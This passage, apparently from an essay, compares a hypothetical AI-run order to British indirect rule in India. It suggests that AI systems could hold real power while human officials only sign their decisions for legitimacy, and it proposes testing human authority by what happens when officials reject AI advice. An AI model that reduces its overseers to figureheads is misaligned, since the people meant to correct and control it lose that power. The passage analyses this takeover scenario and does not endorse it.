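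An AI order with plenty of staff would not have Britain's practical reason to leave real powers with local rulers. If it needed only legitimacy, human officials who signed whatever AI systems gave them might be enough, for as long as the public believed in those officials.

One test of whether a human authority still had power would be what happened when it rejected an AI system's advice. By that test, the Maharaja of Patiala had real power over death sentences after 1860, while the restored Maharaja of Mysore had little even over his state's taxes.
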